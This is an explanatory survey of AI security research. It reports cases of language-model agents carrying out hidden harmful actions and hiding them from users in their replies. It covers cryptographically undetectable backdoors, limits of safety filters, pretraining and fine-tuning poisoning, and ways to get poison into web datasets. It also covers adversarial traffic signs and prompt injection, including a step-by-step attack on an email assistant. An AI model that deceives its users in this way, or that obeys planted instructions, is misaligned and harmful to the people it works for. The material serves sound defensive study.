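
Two results from 2026 extend undetectability to deeper networks. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved a version in which the honest and altered models are so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The result applies to networks that take whole numbers as inputs, begin with a fixed random layer that compresses the input, and have later layers that neither magnify nor shrink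 differences too much. The backdoor also serves a different purpose, letting the supplier find very dissimilar inputs that produce almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues also reported a weakness in the 2022 lattice construction: someone without the secret key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the supplier's.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) studied models closer to those that people download. They inserted backdoors into ordinary pretrained image classifiers and proved that finding them is at least as hard as sparse PCA. However, the proof compares the altered model with a copy of the original with random noise added. A buyer who has the original file can easily see that somebody changed the model, though not whether the change conceals a backdoor.

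These theorems do not show that backdoors are common or that all of them are undetectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit for attackers who can plant a backdoor only through the labels on training data. If the model can learn from those labels which inputs are triggers, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn this too by repeating the training. The contractor who labels the wholesaler's email therefore cannot hide a trigger as securely as the company that trains the model. But the defender must first obtain examples of the trigger, which may be impossible before an attack. The theorem also concerns only reconstructing the trigger rule, not noticing or removing the backdoor.

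A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs. To add 17 and 25, the user picks a random number, say 9, and asks the program for 17 + 9, then 25 − 9, then the sum of the two answers. Each question looks random, so an error planted at 17 + 25 does no harm. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45 per cent, so repeating the procedure and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

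They proved that similar methods work on AI models when the correct answers nearly follow certain simple patterns, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. This condition applies to the real-world task, so a dishonest supplier cannot break it. But nobody has shown that recognising objects in photographs meets the condition, and the paper describes its results as preliminary. Randomised smoothing is not a reliable substitute, because it relies on the model's answers for inputs close to the original, and the supplier can corrupt all of those answers.

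### Filters weaker than the model they protect

Companies often put a filter in front of a language model to block harmful requests. The filter is usually a smaller model, because a large one would add cost and delay. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, if time-lock puzzles exist, there are language models for which no smaller filter can work.

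A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. In the best-known type, the solver must square a number many times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number. The puzzle's maker knows the large number's prime factors and can take a shortcut. Everyone else must do the squarings one after another, so using more computers does not help.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. Software that writes innocent prompts normally chooses among possible words at random. The attacker uses the puzzle and the encrypted request to determine those choices instead, and the resulting prompt looks innocent. The language model recovers the puzzle and the encrypted request from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that is much faster than the model has no time to solve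 the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The theorem proves that such a model exists, but it does not show that commercial models behave this way. Ball and colleagues designed their model to decode hidden requests and acknowledged that its behaviour may be contrived. In the published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they argued that an outside filter ought to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This argument is a good response to promises of a filter that works with any model, but it does not show how often filters fail on ordinary models. Practical tests, in which researchers have broken many filters, are better evidence on that question.

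This theorem does not apply to a filter as powerful as the model. A second theorem, about filters that examine the model's output, holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It applies when harm is very hard to recognise, as with a business plan whose bad effects appear only after a company has followed it.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) derived a related limit without any cryptographic assumption. If a language model can produce any text, a perfect output filter exists only when some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the rules. Such an algorithm exists for a ban on a list of phrases, but not for a ban on all programs that would do something harmful when run, because no algorithm can predict the behaviour of every program. Any filter that blocks every such program must also block infinitely many harmless texts.

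These infinitely many texts may be ones that no model would produce in normal use. Amer and colleagues state that their result sets no minimum on the average error rate and does not show that filters are ineffective. They also identify cases where perfect enforcement is possible, such as when a monitor checks each action of a running program and can stop it. For the wholesaler's email assistant, a rule that it may write only to existing customers is easy to enforce exactly, unlike a rule that it must never write anything harmful. However, the first rule would still let an attacker who is already a customer receive another customer's data.

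### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a trained model can reveal about any one record in its training data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the underlying idea in 2006. According to Cohen and colleagues, the first proof of a guarantee for randomised smoothing used inequalities from research on differential privacy.

Let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in a single record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

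Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

In differential privacy, ε measures the possible loss of privacy, and a smaller value means better protection. Adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. Many practical systems use a looser version that lets the probability exceed this limit by up to a small number δ. To meet the definition, engineers typically limit how much each record can influence a training step and then add random noise, which tends to make the model less accurate.

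The definition limits what an attacker can learn through membership inference. If an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a patient's record was in a hospital's training data, studying a model with an ε of 0.1 can raise that figure to at most 52.5 per cent. The limit is 73 per cent when ε is 1 and 99.97 per cent when ε is 8. At 8, the guarantee alone offers almost no protection, although a real attack may be much less accurate than the limit allows. A claim that a model is "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of ε.

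The guarantee applies to each record, so it is weaker for a person or fact that appears in several records. If ten records describe the same patient and ε is 0.1, the guarantee for that patient is only as strong as an ε of 1. A secret that appears in thousands of emails may have almost no protection. Differential privacy also does not prevent a model from learning general patterns. If a model learns that smokers are more likely to develop a certain disease, an insurer can use that against a smoker whose record was never in the data.

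The same inequality limits how much an attacker can affect the trained model by poisoning one record. This protection weakens quickly as the attacker controls more records. With an ε of 0.1, one false record can make a bad result at most 1.11 times as likely, but with 100 false records the limit rises to about 22,000 times.

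## Experiments that tamper with training data and models

Researchers tamper with training data, train models on it and measure the effect to find out how much poisoned data an attacker needs in practice. This is expensive for language models because pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training, uses billions of words from the web. The results are relevant to design, development and maintenance, since an attacker can poison data in any of these phases.

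### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports what was then the largest experiment of this kind, run by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They tested each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and ran every version three times.

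Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The team measured this with perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every size. Charts published by Anthropic show that the final increase with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and more than 400 for the two largest.

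The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, of which 420,000 is about 0.00016 per cent. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. The number of documents this would require grows with the model:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
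|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

In the experiment, 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest and the largest model. If the percentage of poisoned documents mattered, an attacker would have to write over 20 times as many for the largest model, so larger models would be harder to poison. The number likely stayed the same because the trigger does not occur in ordinary text, so adding clean text does little to contradict what the model has learned about it. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples. Larger datasets draw on more websites, which gives an attacker more places to put the documents.

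Anthropic argued that the finding is less useful to attackers than it may seem, because their main difficulty is getting any document into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Models learn to produce gibberish easily, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They used a model with 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family whose developers published copies saved at many points in training. They resumed training from the halfway point, with poisoned examples making up 0.1 to 5 per cent of the data. The backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, rather than on their share of the data.

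But the attack sometimes needed far more than 250 poisoned examples. When the team used batches of 1,024 examples, all of them poisoned, it succeeded after about four batches, or some 4,100 examples. This held whether the model had completed a quarter, half or nearly all of its normal training. Packing the poison so densely is inefficient, perhaps because a model adjusts its parameters only once per batch and needs several adjustments to learn the behaviour. The number is therefore "near-constant" as the amount of clean data grows, but it can vary with the behaviour and with how the poison is spread.

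The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service. Fine-tuning is the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or adapts it to a task. The language switch worked more than 80 per cent of the time once the training set contained 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether its total size was 1,000 or 100,000. Ninety examples are 9 per cent of the smaller set and 0.09 per cent of the larger. Training settings made more difference than the size of the set. With a set of 1,000, the number of poisoned examples required rose from 20 to 90 when the team cut the learning rate (which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters) to a sixteenth of its highest value.

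### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A backdoor from pretraining is of little use to an attacker if fine-tuning removes it before release. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They then imitated safety training by training poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and similar training brought it close to zero on Pythia. This test favoured the defender because the new examples corrected the behaviour that the attacker had planted, which a real developer would not know.

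A later experiment with agents had a more worrying result. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks on the command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server whenever it saw a file path containing a certain company's name. The user's own request could contain such a path, so the attacker would not have to send the agent anything.

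After all the clean training, the largest agent produced the malicious command on 92.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle-sized agent and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. A prompt counted as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. This measure suits an attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger, but it overstates the risk to one user on one occasion.

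The poison's success depended heavily on its wording. The successful documents stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a routine software fix. When the team instead used sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the largest agent's rate was only 3.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way, but does not correct a false belief about what a situation requires.

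This attack also needed far more poisoned data than the gibberish one. At 0.1 per cent, the poisoned data amounted to roughly half a million documents. The team also tried 2,500 documents, which together contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the earlier study. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the agent then produced the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each, compared with 20 per cent at the full 0.1 per cent. The 2,500-document result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that 250 documents is a poor estimate of what an attack on an agent requires.

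Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that model size had the opposite effect. They poisoned training data to make models prefer one company to a competitor, such as Citroen to Renault. With 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference rose by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning. A 65-million-parameter model retained 7.4 of its 18.6 points.

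Two differences help reconcile these results. Graf and colleagues wrote their poison as questions and answers, a format similar to the sample conversations that also worked badly on agents. They also planted a general preference rather than a response to a trigger, which gave ordinary fine-tuning more opportunity to change it. Both teams used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so neither trend is a safe guide to results at that scale.

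### Getting poison into the training data

All of these experiments started with an attacker who could already tamper with the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could gain that ability.

The first attack exploits the way large image datasets are distributed. To avoid storage costs and copyright problems, their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Some of the domain names have since expired, so anyone can buy them and put different pictures at the same addresses. For 60 dollars a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of each of the ten datasets the team studied, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. The team bought some of the domains, served no pictures from them and recorded who requested any.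 They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier poisoning by this method and found none.

Attackers can also poison training data through Wikipedia. Its volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but AI developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, which copy the articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied can get false text into the snapshot, even if a volunteer removes it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the time of copying to within about half an hour. Without editing anything, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles, although bans and limits on editing would reduce this in practice. Many smaller Wikipedias were more exposed, and the median across the other languages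 was 8.2 per cent.

Wikipedia is only a small part of a modern training set, however. It supplies 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection. Graf and colleagues therefore examined public comment sections, which appear on websites of every kind. They followed comments through each step between a web page and a training set:

- They found comments on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages that a web crawler had collected.
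- When software extracted the text from those pages, 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived.
- Of the pages with surviving comments, 5.5 per cent passed the filters that developers use to remove spam, foreign languages and poor writing.

Multiplying these figures gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13 per cent chance of success. An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 comments in the training set. By the same figures, about 6,300 pages would be enough if the attacker chose only pages with comment sections, and automated software could feasibly try that many.

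The estimate probably overstates what an attacker could do. The team planted comments only in stored copies of pages, and counted every page with comments as open to attack, although some sites require a login or block automated posting. The planted comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not produce a backdoor.

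Some kinds of poisoned data are also more likely than others to survive data preparation. Developers increasingly use language models to rewrite web text before training on it. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of false claims. The gibberish attack, which had the most impressive laboratory result, may therefore be among the easiest to stop, while plain misinformation may be among the hardest.

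### False medical information

A team led by the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, tested that kind of misinformation in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the team replaced 0.001 per cent of a model's training data with false medical claims. Harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8 per cent, while the model's scores on standard language tests did not change.

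That share is about six times the share that 250 documents made up of the largest model's training data in the earlier study. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, it would be 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,500 documents of the same length. One determined person could still produce that many. But the researchers placed the claims in the data themselves, so their result measures the harm poisoned data does, not how easily an outsider could insert it.

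An attacker with access to the model itself does not need to poison any data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, planted false medical facts by altering a model's parameters directly. Mithril Security had demonstrated the same kind of tampering a year earlier. Unlike a model file with ordinary malware hidden in it, the altered file contains only numbers and does nothing unusual when someone opens it.

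### Classifiers and federated learning

Poisoning attacks began with classifiers, for which the simplest method is to change labels. Suppose a spam filter scores each word by the share of training messages containing it that are spam. A word that appears in 200 messages, 180 of them spam, scores 90 per cent. If an attacker relabels 100 of the spam messages as legitimate, the score falls to 40 per cent and the filter starts to treat the word as harmless. With ten times as many messages, the same 100 changes would lower the score only to 85 per cent. For this filter, the effect depends on the share of messages relabelled, so a larger dataset gives protection because it has more correctly labelled messages containing the word to offset the false labels.

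The share also matters when an attacker wants to make a language model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on different shares ε of poisoned text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. This increase, Δ, approximately followed

Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*

where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They proved that *a* should be 2 if the quantity that training minimises changes smoothly with ε. In that case, a tenth of the poison would do only a hundredth of the damage. The trained models did not follow this rule, and *a* was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns much from rare examples, and the more attention training pays to these, the more influence it gives to poison. In their theory *a* is below 2, so small amounts of poison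 do more damage than the smooth case would suggest.

An attacker can tamper with an image model's training data by changing pictures without changing their labels. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a model that learns from images and their captions. They replaced 1,000 of some 400 million images, or 0.00025 per cent, choosing ones whose domains an attacker could have bought for 1,000 dollars in total. The model then misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60 per cent of trials. Attempts to make a safety filter label a harmless picture as obscene succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The team did not vary the size of the dataset, so the experiment does not show whether the number of images required stays constant.

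Federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, gives attackers more direct access to training. Each organisation trains a copy on its own records and sends the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which averages them. If 100 hospitals take part, one hospital's changes normally make up 1 per cent of the average. But a malicious hospital can multiply its changes by 100 to move the average by the full amount it wants. The server can prevent this by limiting the size of each contribution. An attacker could still send small changes in every round, and the server cannot check the records behind them because the method is designed to keep those records private.

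### Retraining and user feedback

As in the wholesaler's example, an attacker can also poison a model during maintenance, through the feedback the operator uses to retrain it. The best-known example is Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users taught to post abuse in 2016. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that many honest users dilute such an attack less than an operator might hope. If the wholesaler's assistant learned as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, 90 false examples among 50,000 messages, or 0.18 per cent, could be enough for a backdoor. An email classifier may learn differently, and an outsider who can only send messages has less control over the training examples than the researchers had.

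Fine-tuning can also weaken the original developer's safeguards. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which normally refuses harmful requests, on data that included harmful questions. The example answers complied when a question contained the trigger and refused when it did not. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. An operator who repeated the usual safety tests after an update would therefore have seen only refusals. As in the other fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data, which the team varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

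Retraining can help the defender as well. When the team trained a model on all the poisoned examples first and then on about 100,000 clean ones, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. An operator who retrains often may therefore unknowingly weaken an old backdoor. This would not help against an attacker who keeps adding poison, since the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training.

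### Checking data and detecting backdoors

Provenance checks are meant to establish where data came from and whether anyone has changed it. The maintainer of a dataset can guard against attackers who buy expired domains by publishing a hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file does. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied now include hashes, but three large datasets released after they first published their findings did not.

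The check is effective but can discard much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had presumably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures, yet a strict check would discard them all. A more tolerant hash that ignores small changes would keep them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to fool it. As with model files, neither kind of check helps if the original was already poisoned. For Wikipedia, the team proposed holding each snapshot back for a day so that it can include volunteers' corrections. They estimated that this would remove 90 per cent of vandalism, compared with 50 per cent for a five-minute delay.

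Developers' existing filters give little protection. In tests by Graf and colleagues, 5.5 per cent of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2 per cent of pages with their original comments. The filters check for good writing, not for attempts to manipulate a model. Graf and colleagues recommend either removing comments before training or filtering them separately.

Testing the finished model is no more reliable. After pretraining, the largest models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean one. On ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never produced the malicious command. Specialised detectors look for unusual text in the input, try to reconstruct the trigger, or search the parameters for patterns typical of backdoors. According to Souly and colleagues, detectors that look for unusual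 input can raise false alarms because real data is full of oddities. Such detectors would also find little unusual in an ordinary file path. For some backdoors, mathematical proofs rule out any efficient detection method.

A defender can instead check what a system does, without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Oermann's team compared a medical model's answers with a database of established medical relationships to catch false claims. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend isolating the agent from the rest of the computer, allowing only approved commands and asking a person to confirm risky ones. They did not measure how well these controls work, but the controls have a clear advantage over filtering the data, because the agent has to issue the malicious command before it can do damage, whatever the trigger is.

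## Experiments that mislead running systems through their inputs

An attacker who cannot tamper with the training data or the model may still control some of a deployed system's inputs. A sticker on a road sign can make a classifier misclassify it, and a sentence in an email can make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Experiments with such inputs mainly concern the deployment phase, although choices made in the design phase determine how much damage a misled model can do.

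### Finding adversarial examples without seeing the model

An attacker who knows the weights of a linear classifier can calculate how to change each pixel of a picture to mislead the classifier. An attacker with only black-box access can work this out by trial and error, as long as the system returns a score with each answer. For a picture with 10,000 pixels, the attacker submits the original, then submits a copy with one pixel brightened, and repeats this for each pixel. If the score rises, that pixel has a positive weight. After 10,001 queries the attacker knows which way to change every pixel, and the resulting attack is as strong as a white-box one.

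A deep network takes more work to attack because each pixel's effect depends on the other pixels, so the attacker has to keep measuring these effects as the image changes. To save queries, attackers usually change many pixels at once in random patterns and keep the changes that help.

Many systems return only a label, such as "stop sign", and most small changes to the picture don't change the label. An attacker can instead start with a picture that already gets the desired wrong label, alter it step by step to look more like the original, and undo any step that makes the label correct. This often takes thousands of queries, which an operator can limit or notice.

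An attacker who develops an attack on a substitute model does not need to query the target, provided that the attack transfers to it. This suits attacks on cars, which have no interface for queries, so testing each guess would mean printing a sign and driving past it.

### Traffic signs in the laboratory and on production cars

Researchers have attacked traffic-sign recognition for years, mostly on academic models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, in a single car. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), of the kind the Belfast review had found missing in the literature. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling US brands.

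The team reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to stop a system detecting a sign. They built each attack on two substitute models and tried it on every sign each car could recognise: stop signs for two of the cars and 25 mph speed-limit signs for three. That made 30 combinations, and they drove past each sign three times.

The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The average in the original papers was 51.6 per cent when the attacks were tried on models other than the ones they were built on. The reported rates were also poor predictors of which attack would work. One attack with a reported rate of 89.8 per cent failed on all four cars, while another with a rate of 18.9 per cent reliably hid a stop sign from one of them. Both successes were against that car, which still recognised the speed-limit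 sign under every attack.

Part of the gap comes from different measures of success. The original papers mostly measured how often a model missed the sign in individual video frames. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The difference matters because many cars keep detected signs in memory. When the team showed a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot, three of the four cars still responded as if it were there.

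To hide a sign from a car with such a memory, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of working at each, it succeeds only 35 per cent of the time. Memory helps attacks that make a car detect a sign that does not exist, because they need to work only once. An independent 10 per cent chance at each of the ten moments gives a 65 per cent chance that the car will detect the false sign and remember it. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to allow for memory, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of about 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less, even with white-box access.

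But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that the team fooled had it. Manufacturers keep their models secret, so the substitutes may have been too different from the real ones. The tests also took place in bright sunshine at 5 mph, with only three runs per combination, so 6.67 per cent is a rough figure. The results are still better evidence about cars on the road than a success rate against an academic model, and they show that a few products can be more vulnerable than the laboratory results suggest.

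### Why a language model can mistake data for instructions

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. When a website looks up a customer in a database, the programmer can write the command in advance and send the customer's name separately. The database then treats whatever the customer typed as a name, even if it looks like a command.

Language models have no such boundary between instructions and data. The software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, earlier messages and the contents of any documents into one sequence of tokens, and the model produces its output from the whole sequence. Developers put markers between the parts, but the model processes these as text too. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that a carefully written document can weaken or bypass the markers.

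The wholesaler's email assistant shows how an attacker can exploit this. The steps below follow a scenario used by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

1. The attacker sends the company what looks like a marketing email. Among the offers is a passage meant for the assistant instead of the staff.
2. An employee asks the assistant whether any urgent messages have arrived.
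3. The model outputs a request to open the inbox. The software carries it out and adds the text of the new emails, including the attacker's, to the model's input.
4. If the model treats the attacker's passage as an instruction, it outputs another request, this time to mark a customer's email about a contract deadline as read.
5. The software carries out this request too, because the assistant has permission to manage the inbox.
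6. The model writes a summary that leaves out both the deadline and the change it has made, so the employee sees nothing wrong.

### Measuring the separation

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to measure the weakness without an attack. Each of its 9,160 tests combines a task, some data and a "probe", an unrelated question with a predictable one-word answer. In one test, the task is to decide whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe instead of analysing it as part of the text.

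The team ran every test twice, once with the probe among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once with the probe in the data, where it should not. The separation score is the share of tests in which the model did not answer the probe in the data, counting only tests in which it answered the probe as an instruction. The score ranges from 0 per cent, for a model that treats instructions and data alike, to 100 per cent, for one that always separates them.

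Nine models scored between 13.3 and 73.2 per cent. Stronger models did not score higher. GPT-4 scored 20.8 per cent, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6 per cent. Zverev and colleagues suspect that stronger models are better at doing two tasks at once and so tend to do both. The top scorer, Google's small Gemma-2B, answered only 36.7 per cent of the probes even when they were presented as instructions.

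The basic test is harsh because the team put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to do what users ask. The team therefore also tried marking the data clearly and telling the models not to follow anything in it. GPT-4's score rose to 95.3 per cent, though it may have had an advantage because the team used it to write much of the test material. The average for the seven models from other developers rose only from 37.5 to 52.6 per cent. Fine-tuning raised that average to 95.5 per cent, but the share of probes the models followed when given as instructions fell from 67.8 to 50 per cent.

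These models are now several generations old, but the experiment also shows why a high average score is not enough. GPT-4 scored 95.3 per cent, yet it still answered roughly 400 questions that it should have treated as data. Those questions were harmless trivia that nobody had designed to get past the model, whereas an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version works.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the cause of prompt injection in models' internal states. Developers use markers to show whether text comes from the user, an outside tool or the model's own reasoning. The researchers placed identical passages between different markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal state which marker was in use. When they applied it to a conversation about gardening, the style of the text outweighed its markers.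 The classifier gave text in the style of the model's reasoning an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning, both when the markers were correct and when they labelled the text as the user's.

Ye and colleagues set agents to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to upload a secret file. Ordinary injections succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time on every model but one. When the hidden text also imitated the model's reasoning, the success rate was between 56 and 70 per cent. In a separate test, rewording such text to keep its argument but remove the style of the model's reasoning cut the success rate from 61 to 10 per cent. A low success rate for familiar attacks may therefore mean only that a model has learned to recognise them.

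Some researchers want to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that perfect prevention is impossible for models that represent the two in the same way and have no enforced separation. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a design that gives a word one internal representation in an instruction and another in data, which improved separation scores even without special safety training. But even complete separation would not stop every attack, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), because false data can mislead an agent that obeys no outside instructions. For example, an invoice that lists the attacker's account number could misdirect a payment without containing a command.

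### AgentDojo

Early tests of prompt injection often used a single question and answer. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a workplace where agents complete whole tasks with tools for email, banking, travel bookings and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing user tasks with attacker goals within each setting gives 629 security tests. A program checks the outcome, for example whether the money has moved, because a language model acting as judge might be misled by the same injection.

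In 2024, the attacks succeeded in under 25 per cent of tests against the best agents, and in 8 per cent when a separate detector screened the incoming text. Without any attack, the same agents completed less than 66 per cent of the user tasks.

Newer models resist the benchmark's fixed attack much better. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a success rate below 10 per cent against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no added defence. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), the rate against Claude Haiku 4.5 was zero under the usual instructions, but the agent often put off payments when the details were incomplete. An agent can therefore score well by hesitating, without recognising the attack. The researchers told it to act without asking for clarification so that the test would measure its resistance to the attack.

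### Public competitions

A fixed set of attacks becomes outdated, so the security company Gray Swan, working with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, pays members of the public to invent new ones in competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a competition held in March and April 2025, and Dziemian and colleagues report the results of another held in late 2025.

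| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| What counted as success | The agent broke a rule it was supposed to follow | In most scenarios, the agent did something harmful and its reply hid this from the user |

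The last two rows show why the similar percentages do not mean that agents had stopped improving. In spring 2025, participants could attack an agent by chatting with it or by planting text for it to find, and every model failed repeatedly in every scenario. Planted text succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for chat. When the goal was a forbidden action rather than a forbidden statement, planted text succeeded in 36.8 per cent and chat in 4.2 per cent.

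The later competition used only planted text but defined success more strictly, since in most scenarios the agent also had to hide the harmful action. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5 per cent of attempts, and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5 per cent. These rates understate how often agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts but hid it well enough in only about half of those cases.

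In other respects the competition favoured attackers. They could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a real outsider would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their figures as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. But even a low success rate gives little protection against attackers who keep trying. Successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, and after about 12,000 attempts participants had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

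According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran the competition again several times between early 2026 and August, and has added a three-week contest against agent software that companies use.

### Whether better models are harder to attack

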